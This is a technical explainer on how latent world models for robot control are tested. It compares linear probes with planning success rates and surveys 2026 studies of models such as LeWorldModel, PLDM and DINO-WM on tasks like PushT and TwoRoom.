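# Testing learned world models: the limits of linear probes and planning, and the cheaper alternatives

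## What is a latent world model, and what is the complaint about how it is tested?

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, given its current state and an action. An agent can use it to try out actions before taking any of them in reality. Some world models output video. A latent world model instead compresses each observation into a vector (or a set of vectors), called the latent, and predicts future latents rather than pixels. Designers hope the latent keeps what matters for action, such as where the objects are and which way they face, and drops the rest. Prediction then takes little enough computation to repeat thousands of times before each move.

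Nobody can spot errors in a latent world model's predictions just by looking at them, as people often can with video frames, because the predictions are lists of numbers. Researchers therefore need indirect tests of whether such a model has captured its environment, and in 2026 the two usual tests drew a good deal of criticism.

### From a picture to a plan

One example is PushT, a small simulated task common in robotics research. The agent moves a blue dot around a plane, seen from above, and uses it to push a T-shaped block into a target pose, meaning a position and an angle. The dot cannot grip, so turning the block to the right angle takes some manoeuvring.

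Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained a model on recordings of this task. It has the two standard parts. The encoder, E, turns the picture at time t, written o_t, into a latent:

z_t = E(o_t)

In LeWorldModel the picture measures 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, about 150,000 numbers, and the latent has 192. The predictor, F, takes a latent and an action and computes the next latent:

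ẑ_{t+1} = F(z_t, a_t)

The hat marks a prediction. Suppose the action a_t drives the dot into one arm of the T. The next real picture will show the block turned by a few degrees, and the encoder will map that picture to some latent z_{t+1}. A good predictor arrives at nearly the same vector without having the picture. Training mostly consists of shrinking the gap between the two over thousands of recorded episodes, with no reward and no label for where the block is. (On PushT the predictor actually takes the last three latents as input, which helps because a still picture carries no information about speed. The equation leaves this out.)

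To predict further ahead, the model uses its own prediction as the next input: ẑ_{t+2} = F(ẑ_{t+1}, a_{t+1}). A chain of such predictions is called a rollout. The model receives no new images during a rollout to correct its predictions, so errors accumulate as the rollout gets longer. When LeWorldModel plans, each rollout has five predictions, and each prediction covers a block of five elementary moves, for a total of 25 moves.

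Planning needs one more ingredient, a picture of the goal, o_g. For PushT this is a picture with the block already in its target pose. The encoder turns it into a latent, z_g = E(o_g), and the planner looks for the H actions whose rollout ends closest to that latent:

a*_t, …, a*_{t+H−1} = the actions that minimise ‖ẑ_{t+H} − z_g‖²

H is the planning horizon. This objective fully specifies the task, so the same model can plan for a different goal if the goal picture is changed, as *DINO-WM* (2024) illustrated on PushT with several goals from one starting position. The usual search procedure is the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples action sequences, keeps the best-scoring ones and samples again around them. The agent then executes some or all of the best sequence, takes a new picture and plans again, a scheme called model-predictive control (MPC).

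The objective uses the distance between two latents as a stand-in for how far the block still has to go. The prediction loss does not guarantee that this assumption holds, because it only trains the next latent to be predictable from the current one and the action.

### The models and tasks that recur

Training on prediction alone can also lead to collapse, where the encoder maps every picture to the same vector. The predictor can then predict perfectly, but the model is useless. The three model families that come up most often in this literature differ mainly in how they avoid collapse.

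LeWorldModel, or LeWM, adds a single term to the loss that keeps the latents spread out by pushing them towards a Gaussian distribution. Its encoder and predictor learn together from pixels, and the 15-million-parameter model trains on one GPU in a few hours. PLDM also trains both parts together, but it uses a seven-term loss to avoid collapse, and the weights of those terms need a lot of tuning. DINO-WM avoids the problem by using DINOv2, an image encoder that others had already trained on a far larger and more varied collection of images. It freezes the encoder, leaving its parameters unchanged, and trains only the predictor. This encoder produces much larger latents, so DINO-WM uses roughly 200 times as many tokens (vectors) as LeWorldModel to represent a picture. Some comparisons also include DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, two agents that learn from reward.

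Many papers use the same four tasks. The percentages below are planning success rates, meaning the share of test episodes in which an agent planning with the model reaches its goal. Wu, Balestriero and Levine (2026) collected them in *VIScore*.

| Task | What the agent has to do | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | Steer a dot to a target in another room, through the only door | 87% | 97% | 100% |
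| PushT | Push a T-shaped block to a target pose | 96% | 78% | 74% |
| Reacher | Bend a two-joint arm, in a plane, into a target configuration | 86% | 78% | 79% |
| OGBench-Cube | Use a robot arm to pick up a cube and place it at a target, in 3D | 74% | 65% | 86% |

No family performs best on every task. Surprisingly, LeWorldModel does worst of the three on the simplest task, which has one dot in two rooms. Maes and colleagues suspect that the task has too little variety for the model's representations to match a Gaussian with so many dimensions.

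### Two tests, three charges

A linear probe is a linear regression or classifier that a tester fits on a frozen model's latents to recover a known quantity, such as the angle of the T. Testers often score it by R², the share of the quantity's variance that the probe explains, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the mean. In a planning test, an agent uses the model to plan in a simulator over many episodes, and the tester counts the successes. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026), a position paper, notes that the evidence for LeWorldModel and for V-JEPA 2, a latent world model trained on video, comes mainly from planning, probing and usefulness in downstream tasks.

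The full complaint is that both tests, linear probing and planning, are model-specific, opaque and computationally demanding. No one paper seems to make all three criticisms of both tests and also offer a single-pass test in their place. The complaint combines points from several critics, most of whom were writing about planning.

One complaint is that the tests are model-specific. Chen (2026), in the first version of *ATM*, called planner-based evaluation "black-box and model-complexity-dependent", meaning that the same protocol makes very different demands on different models. The AI company Reka, in *WorldModelGym*, the announcement of a rival benchmark, objects to the interface. A planner needs something to minimise, so the model has to expose a cost function over its internal states, which a video generator that produces only pixels cannot do. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*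 (2026) adds that existing planners often need different settings for each task and each model. Two success rates can therefore differ because someone tuned one planner more thoroughly.

This complaint is weaker against probes. Each model needs its own probe, because a probe's weights are specific to one latent space. But fitting a probe is quick, and an R² of 0.9 for the block's angle means the same thing for any model, as long as the testers used the same data and the same kind of probe.

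The better-founded complaint is that both tests are opaque, though for nearly opposite reasons. Chen and Reka both object that a planning success rate mixes the quality of the model with the behaviour of the planner. The planner's effect can be large. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) reports that on PushT, a single plan with no replanning reached the goal 12.5% of the time with a small search, but 67.4% of the time with the search settings that came with the released model. Someone who saw only one of these figures could badly misjudge the model.

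A probe tests too little of the system. Wu and colleagues point out that it measures the information in the encoder's output but leaves out the predictor, the planner and the precision the task demands. A probe can confirm that the latent contains the angle of the T even if the predictor gets every collision wrong. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) raises a related worry, citing earlier probing research, that a quantity can be readable from a network's internals even when the network's behaviour does not depend on it. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026), a survey, warns that a latent can do well under probes and still be badly organised for control.

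*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares four working variants of LeWorldModel on PushT. Their planning success ranged from 49% to 93%, while their probe scores differed by less than 0.03 in R². The probes did detect a fifth variant that had collapsed, but they would have been little help in choosing among the four working ones.

The complaint that testing takes too much computation applies only to planning. With the settings that Maes and colleagues used on PushT, CEM samples 300 action sequences in each of up to 30 rounds, or up to 9,000 rollouts per plan. Reka puts the usual figure at around 10,000 per control step. The time this takes depends on the model. Chen found that testing one LeWorldModel-style checkpoint (a saved copy of a model at some point in training) usually took minutes, while DINO-WM could take over an hour. Better planners may also reduce the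 computation. The learned planner in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* needed only 9 rollouts per decision, compared with 9,000 for its strongest competitor.

A linear probe takes very little compute. The probes in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* have a closed-form solution, so they don't need a training loop. But a probe does need labels, such as the true angle of the block in every frame. These are trivial to get in a simulator but inconvenient to get for a real block on a table.

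### What "single pass" can mean

The proposed remedy is a single-pass test, which runs the frozen model once over logged data and computes a score without a simulator or a full planner. This would help a researcher with dozens of checkpoints choose the few to put through a proper planning test. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) similarly recommends measuring the geometry of the latent space under the planner's objective, and lists as advantages that this takes little compute and requires no planning.

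Authors use phrases like Reka's "one model forward pass per real step" loosely. Reka's method needs far less computation than a planner, but its real steps take place in a live environment, so it can't run from a log alone. Tests that can still differ in how much work follows the forward pass. We can sort them into three grades, although the papers that introduce them don't group them this way.

The lightest grade of test requires no fitting. One example is latent rollout consistency, from *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026). The predictor starts from the beginning of a logged episode and rolls forward under the recorded actions. The encoder processes the images the environment actually produced, and the score is the R² between the two series of latents. The tester doesn't need to supply the true state, such as the angle of the T. The weakness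 is that the model is scored against its own encoder, so a collapsed model can do well because its latents are easy to predict.

Raw prediction errors are also hard to compare between models because each model's latent space has its own scale. An error of 0.1 in one model may not be as large a mistake as an error of 0.1 in another. R² corrects for this by dividing the error by the variance of the latents. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (Cheung and He, 2026) instead uses a decoder to express the error in physical units, with a decoder-free measure as a check.

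A decoder of that kind belongs to the next grade, in which the tester fits a small readout afterwards on stored latents. ATM, Chen's own proposal, also belongs here. It trains small networks to recover an action from the latents before and after it. The encoder and predictor stay frozen, and every model gets new readouts. Actions are convenient targets because the log already contains them. The result may depend on the choice of readout, since a more flexible network may recover information that a linear one cannot.

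By this standard, an ordinary linear probe is also a single-pass test, since it needs only a frozen model, logged data and a regression. Probes already take little compute, so any advantage of the newer tests over them must come from what they measure.

The heaviest grade allows a short search inside the model. Wu and colleagues do this for one of the three components of VIScore. They take an expert's logged action, set the state it actually reached as the goal, and run a small search for actions that the model rates even higher. If the search keeps finding them, the model is probably overrating actions that would not work, and the same errors would lead a planner to choose such actions. This is closer to planning than the lighter grades are, and it still needs no simulator. But as with planning, someone has to decide how hard to search, which is part of why planning success rates are difficult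 to interpret.

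## What does a linear probe reveal about a world model, and what does it miss?

A high score on a linear probe is good evidence that the encoder has kept a physical quantity, such as the position of a block. But a planner like LeWorldModel's only compares distances between latents, and those distances can be badly misleading even when the probe is nearly perfect.

### How to fit a probe

Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, reimplemented LeWorldModel and tested it on TwoRoom, where the only thing to recover is the position of a dot. The probe took four steps:

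1. Freeze the model, so that nothing in the test can change its latents.
2. Run the encoder over recorded frames, and store each latent z_i next to the true state s_i from the simulator. Singh used 4,000 frames.
3. Fit a ridge regression on 80% of these pairs. This means choosing the weights W and offset b that minimise Σ‖s_i − (W z_i + b)‖² + α‖W‖².
4. Compute R² on the remaining 20%.

The penalty α‖W‖² discourages large weights, which helps to keep the probe from fitting noise. With ŝ_i for the probe's prediction and s̄ for the mean of the true values, the formula for R² is:

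R² = 1 − Σ(s_i − ŝ_i)² / Σ(s_i − s̄)²

On held-out data R² can fall below 0, because a bad probe can do worse than the mean. Singh's probe scored 0.9977.

Neighbouring frames in a recording are almost identical, so a random split can put near-copies of the test frames into the training set. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider avoid this by holding out whole episodes. So does *PhyLatent* (2026), which proposes training latent world models with the help of physical labels.

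A tester also needs a baseline for the probe's score. One control is to shuffle the labels, so that each latent is paired with the state from another frame, and fit the probe again. This shows what score to expect when the latents and labels are unrelated. Another control is to fit the same probe to an untrained copy of the model or to the raw pixels.

The last comparison is with an MLP probe, a small neural network fitted to the same latents. If it scores much higher than the linear probe, the latents contain information that no weighted sum of them can extract. In Singh's case the MLP probe scored 0.9994, so the linear probe had missed almost nothing.

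### The probe tables for LeWorldModel

Maes and colleagues fitted linear and MLP probes to LeWorldModel, PLDM and DINO-WM. The table gives the Pearson correlation (r) they report between the linear probe's predictions and the true values, with the MLP probe's r in brackets.

| Quantity | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT, position of the dot | 0.974 (0.998) | 0.955 (0.993) | 0.977 (0.999) |
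| PushT, position of the block | 0.986 (0.999) | 0.938 (0.994) | 0.997 (0.999) |
| PushT, angle of the block | 0.902 (0.990) | 0.745 (0.972) | 0.979 (0.995) |
| TwoRoom, position of the dot | 0.996 (1.000) | 0.996 (1.000) | 0.824 (0.999) |
| Cube, position of the cube | 0.997 (0.999) | 0.985 (0.999) | 0.991 (0.998) |
| Cube, yaw (rotation about the vertical) | 0.062 (0.164) | 0.061 (0.106) | 0.176 (0.304) |

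On PushT, the model with better probe results is not always the better planner. LeWorldModel probes better than PLDM on all three quantities and also plans better. But DINO-WM has the highest linear correlation on all three and plans worse than LeWorldModel.

In TwoRoom, linear probe scores do not match planning performance. LeWorldModel and PLDM have the same linear correlation, but PLDM plans better. DINO-WM plans best of the three but has by far the worst linear probe score, so anyone choosing a model by that score would have rejected it. Maes and colleagues conclude that LeWorldModel's shortfall comes from the dynamics model or the planning procedure, since the latent encodes the position.

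The choice of metric also matters, because correlation is unaffected by a constant offset or a wrong scale. For the dot on PushT, DINO-WM has a correlation of 0.977 but a mean squared error of 1.888, compared with 0.052 for LeWorldModel. In most rows the error is very close to 1 − r², as expected if the true values were scaled to a variance of 1. On that scale, an error of 1.888 means an R² of about −0.9, which is worse than guessing the mean.

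All three models fail to encode the cube's yaw. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* defines success on this task as the cube ending up within 4 cm of the target, regardless of its rotation. A tester has to know in advance which quantities the task depends on, because a probe score averaged over the wrong ones could make a usable model look poor.

Probes are most useful when they find that something is missing. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider probed three families of model on simple control tasks and expressed each error as a percentage of the error with shuffled labels. Errors were mostly 0–7% for position and 3–22% for velocity. Models trained on pixels did considerably worse on velocity than models given the true state as input, a weakness that a success rate alone would not have revealed.

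### Probing two Atari models

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, shows why the controls are worth the trouble. The study covers two world models trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 discrete tokens and predicts the next tokens with a transformer. DIAMOND generates the next frame with a diffusion network, so it isn't a latent world model in the strict sense, but a tester can fit probes to the internal activations of any network. Zhang used 10,000 frames per game, with the true positions read from the console's memory. These are the linear R² scores for Breakout, taken from the best layer of each model:

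| Input to the probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The row for raw pixels shows that a linear probe can read the paddle and the score straight from the image, so finding them inside the models is no evidence of learning. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, formalize this condition by counting a world model as "learned" only if no equally simple function could extract the same quantity from the input. By that standard, the ball is the interesting result, even though its probe scores are lower.

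The choice of layer also matters. At one late stage of DIAMOND, the linear probe scored −0.27 for the ball's horizontal position, while the MLP probe scored 0.91. The network still encoded the position, but a tester with only a linear probe would have concluded that it had been lost.

In IRIS, a probe for the ball's horizontal position scored 0.83 on the part that compresses each frame and only 0.85 on the transformer, even though the transformer makes the predictions. Zhang suggests that the transformer mainly models how things change over time, which a probe of single frames can't fully evaluate.

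### Why a perfect probe allows bad distances

Suppose the state of the world is just a position (x, y), and compare two encoders. The faithful encoder outputs (x, y), while the squashed encoder outputs (x, 0.1y), shrinking the vertical direction by a factor of ten.

A probe recovers the position perfectly from either encoder. For the squashed encoder, it puts a weight of 10 on the second number. With a ridge penalty of α = 1, 10,000 samples and a variance of 1 in y, the fitted weight is still 9.9 and R² for y is 0.9999.

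If the goal is at the origin and the planner can end at either A = (1, 0) or B = (0, 2), A is the better choice because it is 1 unit from the goal and B is 2 units away.

| | True distance to the goal | Distance in the faithful space | Distance in the squashed space |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B = (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |

In the squashed space, B appears five times nearer than A, so the planner heads for B. The error is in the objective, because the encoder's information is sound and the search found the objective's minimum.

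The same thing happens with any invertible linear map M. If W recovers the state from z, then WM⁻¹ recovers it from Mz, so an unpenalised probe gets the same R² from both. But the squared distance between two latents that differ by d changes from ‖d‖² to dᵀMᵀMd. The probe can undo this distortion because it is fitted to labels, whereas the planner uses the distances uncorrected.

### Equal probe scores, unequal models

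The comparison of LeWorldModel variants in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* looks like a real-world counterpart of this example. The variants share one architecture and differ in their training losses. Some have extra "heads", small networks that predict things like the recorded action during training and play no part in planning. The probes are ridge regressions with a very light penalty (10⁻⁴), scored on a fixed 20% of the data, and the paper applied the same recipe to every variant on PushT:

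| Variant | Planning success | State, R² | Action, R² | Action towards the goal, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 49% | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| With an inverse-dynamics head | 64% | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| With four heads | 71% | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| With inverse-dynamics and goal-action heads | 93% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Without the anti-collapse term | 2% | −6.14 | 0.14 | −0.67 |

The best planner also has the highest or joint-highest probe score in every column, but few people would choose a model because its R² was 0.80 rather than 0.78. The paper's explanation for the better planning is that latent distances rank candidate plans better in the variants with extra heads, which it measures separately.

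This is good evidence that probes can miss a large difference, but it comes from an early stage of training. Each variant trained for only one epoch, which is why LeWorldModel scores 49% here and 96% in the paper by Maes and colleagues. After ten epochs the best variant reached 98.7%, so most of the gap had closed. Each variant also had only one training run, so some of the smaller differences in success may be due to chance.

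Besides distance, a probe of the encoder misses errors in the predictor. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider planned on CartPole, a task of swinging up and balancing a pole on a moving cart, with the true simulator in place of a learned model. They then added noise to the simulator's predictions. The latent was the true state, so the probes scored a perfect 1 at every noise level, but the reward fell steadily as the noise increased.

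They also showed that a linear probe can score badly when no information has been lost. When they passed the state through an invertible nonlinear mixing function, the linear probe scored badly even without noise, while the MLP probe's score stayed at 1.

Singh ran into the first of these problems by accident. One of Singh's models followed the released configuration files as written, and its predictor received only one of the five moves in each block of actions. It had to predict where the dot would end up without the other four. A corrected model received all five moves. Its prediction loss on held-out data was 36 times lower, but the linear probes scored 0.9977 for the faulty model and 0.9971 for the corrected one.

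A probe score also holds only for the kind of frame the tester used. For three training runs, Singh measured planning success in a 32-pixel imitation of TwoRoom, built to run quickly on a laptop. It looked almost the same as the real environment. The agent did worse than one taking random actions, while the position probe scored 0.99 throughout.

Latents from the imitation were about 25 times farther from the training data than the training latents were from one another. The probe could not have detected this, because Singh had fitted and scored it on real frames.

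### How much depends on the tester's choices?

Probe scores are comparable between models only when testers fit the probes in the same way, and often they don't.

A linear probe's R² can depend on how the probe was fitted as well as on what the encoder learned. In Singh's training logs, R² was 0.992 to 0.997 for the faulty model and only 0.931 to 0.953 for the corrected one, so fixing the data pipeline appeared to have made the encoder about five points worse. The gap shrank to 0.0006 when Singh repaired the stored statistics of a normalisation layer in both models and fitted both probes on the same 4,000 frames. The probes in the training logs had used far fewer frames, and with 192 inputs the ridge penalty had dominated the fit.

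If the squashed encoder shrank y by a factor of 1,000 rather than 10, the same probe with 10,000 samples and a penalty of α = 1 would recover almost nothing of y, with an R² of about 0.02. With a much smaller α it would recover y perfectly, so two testers who chose different values of α could reach opposite conclusions about the same latents.

Probing a larger model involves more decisions. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) averaged the activations over space and time, fitted a linear probe at every layer of its video encoders, and tried 20 combinations of learning rate and weight decay for each probe. Averaging is convenient because a video encoder outputs many vectors per clip, but it can remove the information the probe is meant to detect.

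In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) tested whether V-JEPA 2's output differs between videos of archery and bowling, which involve different grips. The model outputs 1,568 vectors for a 16-frame clip. The difference was not significant when Liu averaged the vectors within each time step (p = 0.357), but it was highly significant when Liu kept all the vectors separate. Some of that change may reflect having 94 times as many vectors in the test, but it's plausible that averaging the few patches showing a hand with the many showing background hid the signal.

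The overall score also depends on which quantities are probed. On OGBench-Cube, *PhyLatent*'s model had an overall R² of 0.874, compared with 0.744 for LeWorldModel. Nearly all of the difference came from the pose of the robot's gripper, where the models scored 0.982 and 0.654. On the pose of the cube, they scored 0.789 and 0.779. *PhyLatent* used related physical quantities as training targets, and it sensibly treats the probe as a measure of what can be decoded, not as independent validation.

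The objection that probes are model-specific has some merit, but a tester can address it fairly simply by keeping the frames, data split, penalty and targets the same and refitting the probe for each model. Comparing R² values copied from different papers is much less reliable.

### Does the model use what the probe finds?

A flexible enough probe might learn to compute the answer itself, and its score would then reflect the probe rather than the model. This problem first came up in research on language models, where John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019, which give each word an arbitrary label. A probe that also does well on these is probably memorising, so the gap between its scores on the real task and the control task is more informative than either score alone.

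Liu calls this the attribution problem and argues that control tasks don't fully remove it. Liu's alternative, part of a framework called AI Mother Tongue, sorts the frozen encoder's vectors into eight symbols without using labels, then tests whether the symbols occur at different rates in different kinds of video. The rates did differ, but the symbols carried at most 0.117 bits of information about the category, out of a possible 3. Since the sorting isn't trained to distinguish grips or motion, Liu attributes any structure in the symbols to the encoder.

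The method gives up a probe's most useful feature, that it tests for a named physical quantity. Archery and bowling videos also differ in scenery, as Liu acknowledges, so the symbols may have little to do with grip. The attribution problem seems much less serious for linear probes. Singh's linear probes on LeWorldModel's latents have 193 parameters per quantity and were fitted on 3,200 frames, which leaves little room for memorising.

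Li and colleagues, drawing on Yonatan Belinkov's 2022 review of probing, recommend testing whether a network uses the information a probe can decode by changing the network's internal state and seeing whether its output changes. Amnesic probing, another method from language research, removes that information and checks whether the network behaves differently.

Zhang pushed the activations of one layer of IRIS along directions that the probe had found. The further the push, the more the predictions changed, with correlations of at least 0.96. Pushing along the paddle's direction had about 16 times as much effect as pushing along the ball's. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the model uses these directions, but the evidence is weaker than that because there is no comparison with random directions. A large enough push in almost any direction might disturb the predictions.

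### The cost of labels

Probing requires little computation, so most of the effort goes into obtaining labels. Singh ran every probe on a laptop with 8 GB of memory and no GPU.

*PhyLatent* has the most useful figures on how many labels a probe needs. It used at most 12,000 frames per task and fitted the probe on 70% of them. For LeWorldModel on the cube task, R² rose with the share of those training frames that had labels:

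| Share of training frames | Frames, at most | LeWorldModel, R² | *PhyLatent*, R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84 | 0.268 | 0.610 |
| 5% | 420 | 0.633 | 0.836 |
| 10% | 840 | 0.694 | 0.854 |
| 100% | 8,400 | 0.744 | 0.874 |

A person could label 840 frames by hand in a few days, enough to get most of the way to the final score. The same model also scores higher in every row. But the gap between the two models shrinks from 0.34 to 0.13, so anyone using few labels should compare models only at equal numbers of frames and shouldn't rely much on the size of the difference.

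### The case for simple probes

Despite the linear probe's weaknesses, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that replacing it with something more powerful, such as fine-tuning the whole model to output the physical quantity, makes the test worse because it changes the model being tested. Their protocol, PhyIP, keeps the model frozen, fits a single linear map, and scores that map on conditions outside the training range.

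Their clearest experiment uses a transformer trained to predict the paths of orbiting bodies. It tests whether the transformer's activations contain the gravitational force, which the model never received as a label. The table gives the correlation with the true force across 50 unfamiliar test sets.

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw input | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the frozen model (PhyIP) | 0.91 |
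| MLP probe on the frozen model | 0.88 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 0.05 |

Someone who had only fine-tuned the model would have concluded that it had learned nothing about gravity. Internò and colleagues traced the failure to the fine-tuning data, in which the star always had the same mass. Training on this narrow set weakened the model's encoding of speed and radius, and without the radius it could not express an inverse-square law. They group MLP probes with fine-tuning as "invasive" methods, but the MLP probe did nearly as well as the linear one here, so the damage came from changing the model's weights.

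Fine-tuning can also overstate what a model contains. Every model predicted a simulated supernova poorly, and the linear probe failed as expected, with an average error of about 140% and a correlation of about 0.2. Full fine-tuning cut the error to 18% and raised the correlation to 0.71. The fine-tuned model had learned the task from the labels, so its score didn't measure what the original model had contained.

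Internò and colleagues also derive a reason to expect linear probes to work. It applies to models that predict the next state by adding a learned update to the current one:

probe error ≤ C₁ε + C₂K²Var(x) + O(Δt⁴)

Here ε is the model's prediction error, K measures how sharply the physical quantity curves as a function of the state x, and Δt is the time step. If a model predicts well and the quantity is close to linear, some linear probe must be able to recover how that quantity changes. The paper also takes the formula to mean that a probe will fail on a model that predicts badly. An upper bound can't establish that, although it did happen with the supernova.

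These results are good evidence that linear probes are better than fine-tuning for finding out what a model contains. They are less relevant to planning, because the models in the study predict physical systems that nobody is controlling, and no planner uses their latents. The paper also acknowledges that a linear probe will do poorly on quantities that a model encodes in a strongly nonlinear way.

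PhyIP's probe predicts a physical quantity at the next time step from the activations that the model uses to make its own prediction. It would be worth doing the equivalent for LeWorldModel by fitting the probe to predicted latents as well as encoded ones. That would detect a faulty predictor like Singh's, but not the squashed distances.

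## Why is a planning success rate hard to interpret?

A planning test runs the whole system, so unlike a probe, it can reveal a faulty predictor or misleading latent distances. But the result is a single percentage that depends on the planner and the test's settings as well as the model. In one case, changing only the settings lowered a frozen model's score from 84% to 8%.

### How the test works

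Maes and colleagues test LeWorldModel on TwoRoom in five steps:

1. Pick a random frame from a recorded episode, and put the simulator in that state.
2. Use the frame 25 moves later in the same recording as the goal picture. The recorded agent got from one to the other, so the goal must be reachable.
3. Encode both pictures and search for a plan with CEM.
4. Execute the plan, which covers 25 moves, then take a new picture and plan again.
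5. Stop after 50 moves at most, and count a success if the dot gets close enough to the goal. Singh gives the threshold as 16 units, in an arena about 192 units across.

The released settings use 50 episodes, so each one is worth two percentage points of the success rate.

CEM, in step 3, starts from a Gaussian distribution over action sequences, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for every action. Each round then goes as follows:

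- Sample 300 action sequences from the distribution.
- Roll each one out through the model, and score it by the squared distance between the last predicted latent and the goal's latent.
- Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest scores, called the elites.
- Replace the distribution's mean and variance with those of the elites.

If the goal is to the right, most of the first elites will be sequences that happened to drift right. The second round samples around their average, and the spread shrinks as the elites become more alike. After 10 rounds in TwoRoom, or 30 on PushT, the planner executes the average of the last elites without ever scoring that average. CEM isn't guaranteed to find the best plan, and it performs worse as the number of possible actions grows.

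A planning success rate depends on the model's encoder and predictor, but also on five things outside the model: the cost function, the amount of search, how often the agent replans, which goals the tester picks, and how close to the goal counts as success.

### Search and replanning

*Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* repeatedly reset the simulator and executed the planner's candidate action sequences to find out how much the planner contributes. The table shows its results for JEPA-WM, a model with the same frozen image encoder as DINO-WM. In PointMaze, the agent pushes a ball through a U-shaped maze. The small search scores 320 sequences per plan, and the large search, the released setting, scores 9,000. Figures are percentages of 144 episodes, and the last three columns describe the final round of candidates when the agent plans only once.

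| Task | Search | Success with replanning | Success with one plan | At least one candidate works | Top-scored candidate works | Random candidate works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | Small | 89.6 | 61.8 | 90.3 | 56.2 | 34.0 |
| PointMaze | Large | 91.0 | 77.1 | 91.7 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| PushT | Small | 36.1 | 12.5 | 26.4 | 18.1 | 1.8 |
| PushT | Large | 68.1 | 67.4 | 68.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

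On PushT, success depends mostly on the size of the search, and replanning adds almost nothing once the search is large. Replanning matters more on PointMaze, where it raises success from 77.1% to 91.0% with the large search and brings the small search to nearly the same rate.

Replanning can also hide bad choices. With the small search on PointMaze, the final candidates included a working sequence in 90.3% of episodes, but the highest-scoring candidate worked in only 56.2%. The success rate with replanning was 89.6%, which doesn't show how often the model scored a failing sequence above a working one.

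After the large search, the top-scored candidate is no more likely to work than a random one from the same round. This is less damaging to the model than it sounds, because the same score has already guided 29 rounds of selection and raised a random candidate's chance of working on PushT to 66.7%. The remaining candidates are similar to one another, and the score is poor at separating them.

Limited search can also lower a good model's success rate. *IMWM* (Gao, Han et al., 2026) replaced LeWorldModel's predictor with the simulator's true dynamics and kept the encoder, cost function and amount of search the same. Success rose only from 66.2% to 76.8% on OGBench-Cube, and fell from 87.7% to 85.5% on TwoRoom.

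In 86 of the 87 failed episodes in TwoRoom, and 127 of the 139 on the cube task, the candidates that Gao and colleagues logged from the agent's two searches included no working sequence. They then put the learned predictor back and used recorded demonstrations to guide the search and help score the candidates. Success rose to 99.2% in TwoRoom and 94.7% on the cube task. So with the standard planner, a success rate in the 80s in TwoRoom is very weak evidence of how good the predictor is.

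### Did the search fail, or the score?

*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a simple way to diagnose a failed episode. The tester uses the planner's own cost function to score the expert's actions, which are known to reach the goal picture. If these actions score better than every candidate the planner tried, the search failed, because the planner would have chosen them if it had found them. Otherwise the scoring failed, because some candidate scored at least as well as a plan that works.

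On PushT, 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures were search failures, as were 23 of JEPA-WM's 28. On Metaworld, a set of 3D tasks for a robot arm, all 67 of DINO-WM's failures were scoring failures. The success rate alone gives no hint of this difference, although it determines what would help. Making the search four times larger raised DINO-WM's successes on PushT from 62 to 70 out of 96, but on Metaworld they went from 45 to 43 out of 112. (JEPA-WM's rose from 27 to 34 on Metaworld, which could easily be chance.)

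This diagnosis depends on the reference solution. A search failure means that the model scores this particular good plan higher than the plan the search returned, but a bigger search still might not find the reference plan.

### How a planner exploits a model's errors

More search can fail to help because the planner tends to pick plans that the model overrates. The predicted cost of a plan is its real cost plus some error. Suppose a planner compares N plans that are equally good in reality, and the errors are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The plan with the lowest predicted cost is simply the one with the luckiest error, and it looks better than it is by roughly

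σ√(2 ln N)

This comes to 2.1σ for 10 plans and 4.3σ for 9,000. Decision analysts call the effect the optimiser's curse. It does little harm when σ is small compared with the real differences between plans, but when σ is large, searching more plans mostly finds plans with larger errors.

The formula assumes a fixed set of candidates, but CEM samples each new round near the best candidates from the previous one. This may make the problem worse, because the search can drift towards actions the model overrates. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that minimising the final latent distance does not keep the plan close to the recorded actions. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes a similar problem in planners that follow gradients instead of sampling. The search reaches states that were not in the training data,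 where the model's errors compound.

The Metaworld failures fit this account well. The expert's actions have a real cost of 0, but the model predicted a cost of 0.58 for them and 0.32 for the plans that CEM chose. In all 68 tasks where CEM's lowest-cost candidate failed, its real cost was higher than predicted, by a median factor of 2.3. The larger search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of the 112 tasks, but the changes in predicted cost were almost uncorrelated with the changes in real cost.

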